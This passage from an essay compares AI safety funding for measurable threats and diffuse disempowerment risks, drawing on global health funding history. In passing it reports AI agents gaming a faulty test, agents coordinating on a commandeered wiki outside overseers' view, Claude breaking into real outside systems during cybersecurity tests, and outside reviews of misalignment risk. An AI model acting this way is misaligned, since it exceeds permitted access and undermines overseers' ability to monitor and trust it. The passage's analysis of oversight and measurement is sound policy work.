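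AI's effects on politics are even harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many social systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people. Workers' share of the economy has a long, stable record, so a sharp fall would stand out. There is no comparable record of citizens' influence over their government, and long before AI, people disagreed about how much influence voters had. Laws were also becoming hard to read for reasons unrelated to AI.

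Some of the proposed measures would require difficult decisions about what to count. If a lawyer spends ten minutes correcting a contract that an AI system drafted, statisticians would have to decide how much of the fee to count toward AI's share of the economy. Two countries with identical law firms could report very different figures because their statisticians made different decisions.

Many effects also involve more than one company's products. Suppose someone asks one company's chatbot about her marriage, another's about her career and a third's about her savings. Each company would see only occasional requests for advice and count them as mild reliance. Only someone with all three sets of records could see that she leaves nearly every major decision to AI. Companies could pool their data, but this would raise a much greater privacy problem than the one that limited Anthropic's researchers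 to single conversations. Vaid's networks leave a similar gap because they never mixed models from different developers.

Even a clear trend may be hard to explain. In conversations that users rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers say they can't attribute the rise to any model from their data. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

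*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) characterizes gradual loss of control as involving many AI systems, with no single agent causing a single defining event. Managing this risk would therefore depend largely on how society adopts AI after release and whether people's needs are met. Companies run their safety tests too early to observe either.

People can measure a harm without knowing who caused it. Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risks to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air without tracing it to particular chimneys. Attribution becomes essential when a law or a company's framework must specify who has to change their behaviour. For measurement alone, the lack of a baseline is a more serious problem than the lack of attribution.

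### Is a partial number better than none?

Supporters of measurement argue that a neglected risk needs numbers to compete for money and attention. Kulveit and colleagues list measurement first among their four kinds of response, and Wei Dai similarly advises making obscure problems visible. Clear numbers helped child health campaigns in the 1980s, but nobody seems to have shown that better data on a diffuse AI risk led funders to spend more on it.

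Risks that are easier to measure don't always get more attention, either. The International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts in 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, but included sections on jobs and human autonomy. A data centre's electricity use is surely easier to measure than a person's autonomy, so measurability can't have been the deciding factor.

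The opposing worry is that people will treat the part of a risk they can count as the whole of it, as some health donors did with vaccination rates. Suppose Anthropic promised to halve its rate of severe disempowerment potential. It could train Claude to help users think through their own choices, but it could also train Claude to end every script with "but this is your decision", which might lower the sorting model's score while users sent the same messages as before. Vaid's agents similarly passed the faulty test without solving the problem.

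This worry is strongest when somebody has a reason to improve the number. ADP gains nothing from a smaller gap between young workers, so its payroll records are fairly safe from this kind of distortion. By contrast, Anthropic designed and ran the measurement of its own product, although it published unflattering results.

Waiting for a complete measure is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. If the effects are as hard to reverse as Kulveit and colleagues believe, conclusive data could arrive too late to be useful. In that case, a partial measure that gives some warning is worth having, provided it would change if the larger risk were growing.

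Some existing measures pass that test better than others. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the gap among young workers would probably widen for a while, and workers' share of the economy would fall. But if a government ministry handed most of its decisions to AI systems and stopped responding to letters from the public, citizens would lose influence, yet the rate of severe cases in their conversations with Claude might not change. That rate, fewer than one conversation in a thousand, would therefore not show that people were still in charge.

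## How should safety effort be divided between measurable and diffuse risks?

Even with a good measure of a diffuse risk, a funder would know only that the risk was growing, not how much money to move to it from bioweapons tests. The right amount depends on how much harm each risk could do, how much each risk would fall with more work, and what other funders already pay for.

### Why measurable threats might come first

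A biological attack or a major cyberattack could do enormous damage within weeks, before anyone could correct a mistake. Citizens would probably lose their influence over years, which gives governments some chance to change course, unless Kulveit and colleagues are right that the early steps are hard to reverse. A funder who can afford only one kind of work this year therefore has good reason to start with preventing such attacks. Health donors who began with a measurable disease got results. PEPFAR very probably saved many lives, and the evidence that it harmed other patients is weak or disputed.

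Safeguards already exist for some of these threats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a reply to a critic that the company has strong biological safeguards because trials of its models gave concerning results and because it had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse them for bioweapons (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He was defending his company's record, and the blocked attempts might not have led to attacks. But nobody has even roughly equivalent safeguards against the loss of citizens' influence, so an extra million dollars spent on that problem might buy little more than a better definition of it.

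Existing safeguards against measurable risks need work too, so there is evidently still useful work to fund there. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document, Anthropic's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons got worse after it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations.

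Regulators also need something they can check. An inspector can find out whether a company ran a test, what the model scored and whether the filters were on. If a law told companies to "preserve human influence", the inspector and the company would first have to agree on what that meant.

Capability tests also support judgements about risks that are much harder to measure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting on harmful aims of their own (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that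 its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review was fairly light.

If funders had cut capability testing to pay for other work, they would have weakened the main reason for thinking these models safe. But that reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and it depends on how good the tests are. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

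The review is therefore an argument for harder capability tests and for alignment research that would still reassure people once models are capable enough to do harm, but it gives no reason to move money to diffuse risks.

### What the next dollar does

Someone can accept all of this and still want to move money, because the most important area is not always the best place for the next dollar. Suppose funders have $100 million to divide. They spend M million on measurable threats and D million on diffuse risks, and the benefit is:

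total benefit = 3·ln(M) + ln(D)

The logarithm, ln, gives diminishing returns. Going from $5 million to $10 million in an area does as much good as going from $25 million to $50 million. The 3 means the measurable area matters three times as much.

| Split, measurable to diffuse | Benefit per extra $1m, measurable | Benefit per extra $1m, diffuse | Diffuse compared with measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
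| 95 to 5 | 0.032 | 0.200 | 6.3 times |
| 90 to 10 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 3 times |
| 75 to 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | equal |
| 60 to 40 | 0.050 | 0.025 | half |

The best split is 75% for measurable risks and 25% for diffuse ones, where moving a dollar either way gains nothing. At 95 to 5, the next dollar does about six times as much good on diffuse risks as on measurable ones, even though diffuse risks matter only a third as much. $100 million split 95 to 5 does no more good than $80 million split 75 to 25.

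Now suppose the funder considers diffuse risks important but can't measure the benefits of work on them, and counts those benefits at a tenth of their value. The next dollar for diffuse risks then seems to do only 0.63 times as much good as the next dollar for measurable risks, so the funder keeps choosing measurable risks until the split is about 97 to 3 in their favor.

A tenfold discount is reasonable if the funder expects nine-tenths of the apparent benefit to be illusory, but not if it just can't tell which projects succeeded, because the average benefit is the same whether or not anyone can identify the successes. Funders could easily count the same doubt twice, by giving diffuse risks a low weight because research on them seems unpromising and then discounting what that research achieves.

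The example depends heavily on its assumptions. If measurable threats matter 19 times as much as diffuse ones, 95 to 5 is the best split. Assuming logarithmic returns also makes the first dollars in any neglected area look very valuable, even if the research is hopeless. A new field may achieve nothing until it has a dozen competent people, and if only 20 people can do the work, multiplying its budget by five would mostly raise their salaries. The 95 to 5 split is also hypothetical, because the available counts of papers and grants are too rough to estimate the real one.

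Each funder should look at the whole field's spending instead of its own. Suppose the field spends $95 million on measurable risks and $5 million on diffuse ones, and the right split is 75 to 25. A new funder with $10 million should give all of it to diffuse risks, which would then have $15 million, still short of the $27.5 million they should get. If the funder instead split its own money 75 to 25, diffuse risks would get only 7% of the field's total.

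### Where AI differs from health

Health donors made no money from HIV, whereas AI companies fund a good deal of safety research while selling the systems that create the risks. The critic Amodei was answering had listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, which Amodei regards as ordinary business. A company with such bills needs many customers. A biological filter inconveniences few of them, although Amodei says the safeguards were commercially costly. Many diffuse risks, however, grow with sales. This makes neglect of diffuse risks more likely in AI than the history of health funding suggests, and strengthens the case for funding from outside the companies.

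Health researchers could also count deaths later, and use household surveys to correct false vaccination figures. AI safety researchers have no comparable count of outcomes for either measurable or diffuse risks. Capability tests measure what a model can do, but not how many lives the testing has saved. If there is no biological attack in the next ten years, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody competent may have tried.

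This weakens the measurable side's advantage. A funder who discounts work on diffuse risks because nobody can verify the benefit should discount bioweapons tests for the same reason, though perhaps by less. If the two discounts were equal, they would cancel out and the best split in the example would return to 75 to 25.

Health donors also had decades to correct their course. Forty-five years passed between the Declaration of Alma-Ata and the latest international agreement to strengthen shared health services. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

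The speed of AI progress is a reason to spend most of this year's money on measurable threats, because a dangerous model may arrive before researchers agree on how to study diffuse risks. It is also a reason to spend a little now on work that can't be done later. Researchers could still build a better virology test in 2030, but by then it would be too late to record how officials made decisions in 2026.

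### Reserving a share

Health donors have tried several remedies for neglect, and the simplest is to set aside part of the budget for shared systems. Gavi's board narrowly voted to do this in December 2005. For *The Health Systems Funding Platform*, Hill, Vermeiren and colleagues (2011) interviewed 24 people involved in global health funding. Some of them partly credited the modest success of Gavi's scheme to its limits, as it received 13% of Gavi's funds and concentrated on removing obstacles in health systems. Interviewees called the Global Fund's experiment with dedicated health systems funding "messy", and the Global Fund dropped it after one round.

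Both boards argued over whether to broaden their organisation's work, as an AI funder would. Opponents feared that broader work would dilute the mission and damage the organisation's reputation for competence. Supporters replied that the easy gains were already gone and that essential donors would leave otherwise.

A reserved share can also end up paying for much the same things as before. The Global Fund's spending on health systems rose from $3.27 billion in 2017–2019 to $4.9 billion in 2020–2022. Salisbury, Nawaz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambitions and realities*, went through budgets from both periods in seven countries and asked three things about each item:

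- Would it help several health services?
- Would the effect outlast the funding?
- Would it change how the system worked, instead of just supplying it?

An item counted as "strengthening" the system if the answer to at least two of the questions was yes. Rules for checking data qualified, while vehicles and fuel did not. In both periods, much of the money went to items that did not qualify, and the share for strengthening fell in three of the seven countries, although the Fund had asked for more of it. In Senegal, only 6% of the 2017–2019 money for information systems went to the shared national system. Most of the rest went to separate systems for individual diseases.

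Salisbury and colleagues partly blame three-year grants, which put countries under pressure to spend quickly and show progress. That is easier to do with equipment than with a new way of managing clinics. Experts on health systems seldom helped design the grants, and the Fund's reviewers rarely commented on this part of an application. The study judged plans rather than results, and some of the money that failed its test was not wasted, since supervisors need vehicles to visit clinics.

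An AI foundation that reserved 10% of its grants for diffuse risks could run into the same trouble. After three years, those grants might have produced only several dashboards and a questionnaire about chatbots. The foundation would do better to make grants of at least five years and have people who study institutions help choose them. It could also ask the same three questions about each proposal. A national statistics office's ongoing record of which government decisions rely on AI would pass, but a single test of one model's skill at political persuasion probably wouldn't.

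### Staff who can switch risks

The diagonal approach avoids a separate budget by using money meant for one disease to fund things that other patients need. In Mozambique, Pfeiffer and colleagues found that 70% of pregnant women who tested positive for HIV were lost to care before they registered at separate HIV hospitals, compared with 25% where ordinary clinics offered both pregnancy care and HIV treatment. At 28 facilities, the share of tuberculosis patients tested for HIV rose from under 5% to over 90%. HIV money also paid for the basic training of 112 maternal and child health nurses and helped to employ new nurses until the health ministry could hire them.

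These results suggest that sharing clinics was good for HIV patients, though the separate hospitals also had more patients to keep track of. The evidence of benefits for everyone else consists of buildings, equipment and trained staff, not better health. Still, Zambia's clinics had needed extra nurses more than anything else.

The closest AI equivalent is a testing team whose staff can switch to another risk. A funder could pay for people with general skills, such as designing experiments and handling data, and let the director reassign a fifth of their time without asking permission. The team would produce fewer virology results this year but could respond to an unexpected risk.

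People can switch easily only between similar kinds of work. Polio officers in Nigeria could trace Ebola contacts because it was so similar to their usual work. An engineer who tests models for hacking skills could probably move to studying how AI agents copy one another's cheating, but would need years of training to study how a parliament loses influence. Flexible testing staff are therefore a better remedy for the neglect of new technical risks than of political ones.

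### One system for many funders

Even generous funders can burden a country if each has its own plan, accounts and reports. Governments and global health organisations agreed to change this in the Lusaka Agenda of December 2023. It calls for donors to support one national plan, strengthen primary care and help countries pay for more of their own services.

Center for Global Development's *Is the New Pandemic Fund Where Vertical Can Finally Meet Horizontal?* calculates that the share of Global Fund money paid to government bodies fell from 80% in 2003 to 40% in 2021. Nine months after the Lusaka Agenda, there was still no agreed way to measure progress. Witter and Baker (2024), in *Tracking Delivery on the Lusaka Agenda*, proposed seven indicators, including the share of donor money that passes through governments' own financial systems, and suggested that each organisation aim for more than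 50% by 2030. Gavi had reached 41% in 2023 on a similar measure that counted cash but not vaccines and other supplies.

Witter and Baker chose their seven from a list of 33 partly because they were measurable, so even an agenda meant to reduce the harm from narrow targets may end up with narrow targets of its own. Africa's public health agency has since completed a monitoring framework, and Malawi has adopted the principle of "one plan, one budget, one report". But Think Global Health, which supports the agenda, says the wider commitments "have yet to be translated into action". It is too early to know whether patients have benefited.

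Incident reporting could be the shared system for AI. Several laws now require reports, but each has its own definitions and deadlines. A common form would let officials compare incidents across companies and types of harm. Voluntary disclosure is not enough. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before the public did.

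The Lusaka experience suggests agreeing on a few definitions before setting up the system. A form for single incidents would miss harm that builds up slowly, so companies would also need to file regular reports, such as yearly figures on how many users rely heavily on their chatbots, even when there had been no incident.

### Outside checks

Gavi eventually required household surveys and independent checks of official vaccination data. AI companies have started to accept similar checks. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices.

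Outside checks can help even before they begin. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, later found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

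But an AI auditor depends heavily on the company it audits. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it removed nothing. It shared much more private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Household surveyors didn't have this problem, because they got their answers from families, not from the clinics they were checking.

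*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. The last objection is the hardest to answer without a law. However, METR does disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

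Audits alone won't correct the neglect of diffuse risks, because an auditor who reviews a company's risk report starts with the company's own list of risks. A more independent arrangement would let the auditor add at least one risk a year that the company had left out.

### Money without earmarks

When money runs short, shared systems are easy to postpone. The Global Fund's latest appeal raised $11.34 billion, 37% less than its target, according to the Center for Global Development. Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations* reports that countries will get $10.78 billion for 2026–2028, compared with the $13.1 billion originally planned for the previous three years, which the Fund had already cut by $1.43 billion. The Global Fund's *Grant Adaptation Measures for Grant Cycle 7* (2025) states that the aim was to "preserve and enable lifesaving services". That priority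 is easy to defend, because patients who miss their HIV drugs can die. An AI foundation that wants to protect work on diffuse risks should decide how while its budget is growing, because it will face the same kind of pressure in its first bad year.

Some reformers would rather remove the earmarks. The Center for Global Development's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* proposes that donors enriched by AI spend $2.55 billion a year on health in countries with committed governments. Of that, $2.5 billion would go through the ordinary budgets of six to ten of the poorest such countries, and $50 million would help up to 30 countries build institutions that decide which treatments to pay for.

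The proposal compares two imaginary clinics in a poor country. One offers the four most cost-effective treatments for any disease and saves 117 years of healthy life per $1,000. The other offers the four most cost-effective HIV treatments and saves 52. The first clinic was bound to do at least as well because it could choose from all treatments, including those for HIV, but the size of the gap shows how much healthy life can be lost by earmarking money for one disease.

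The proposal also estimates that money given to governments' health budgets would save a year of healthy life for about $200, or five years per $1,000, which is a tenth of what the HIV clinic achieves. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a government can't restrict itself to four treatments. The proposal acknowledges that mosquito nets would save more healthy life per dollar, but argues that stronger institutions will keep producing benefits after donors leave. Its author, who has managed a programme of the kind it recommends, may be right, but nobody can yet measure most of those benefits.

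The same bet in AI would be to fund a public institute for five years and let it choose which risks to work on. The funder would probably see fewer results in the first two years than if it had paid for bioweapons tests. The health proposal's limit on donor funding would be worth copying. Donors would give at most half as much as a government already spends on health, so their contribution could grow only if the government's did. If a foundation tied its grant to an institute's public budget in this way, a finance ministry would lose more money by cutting its own spending when the grant arrived, as Uganda's finance ministry had planned to do.
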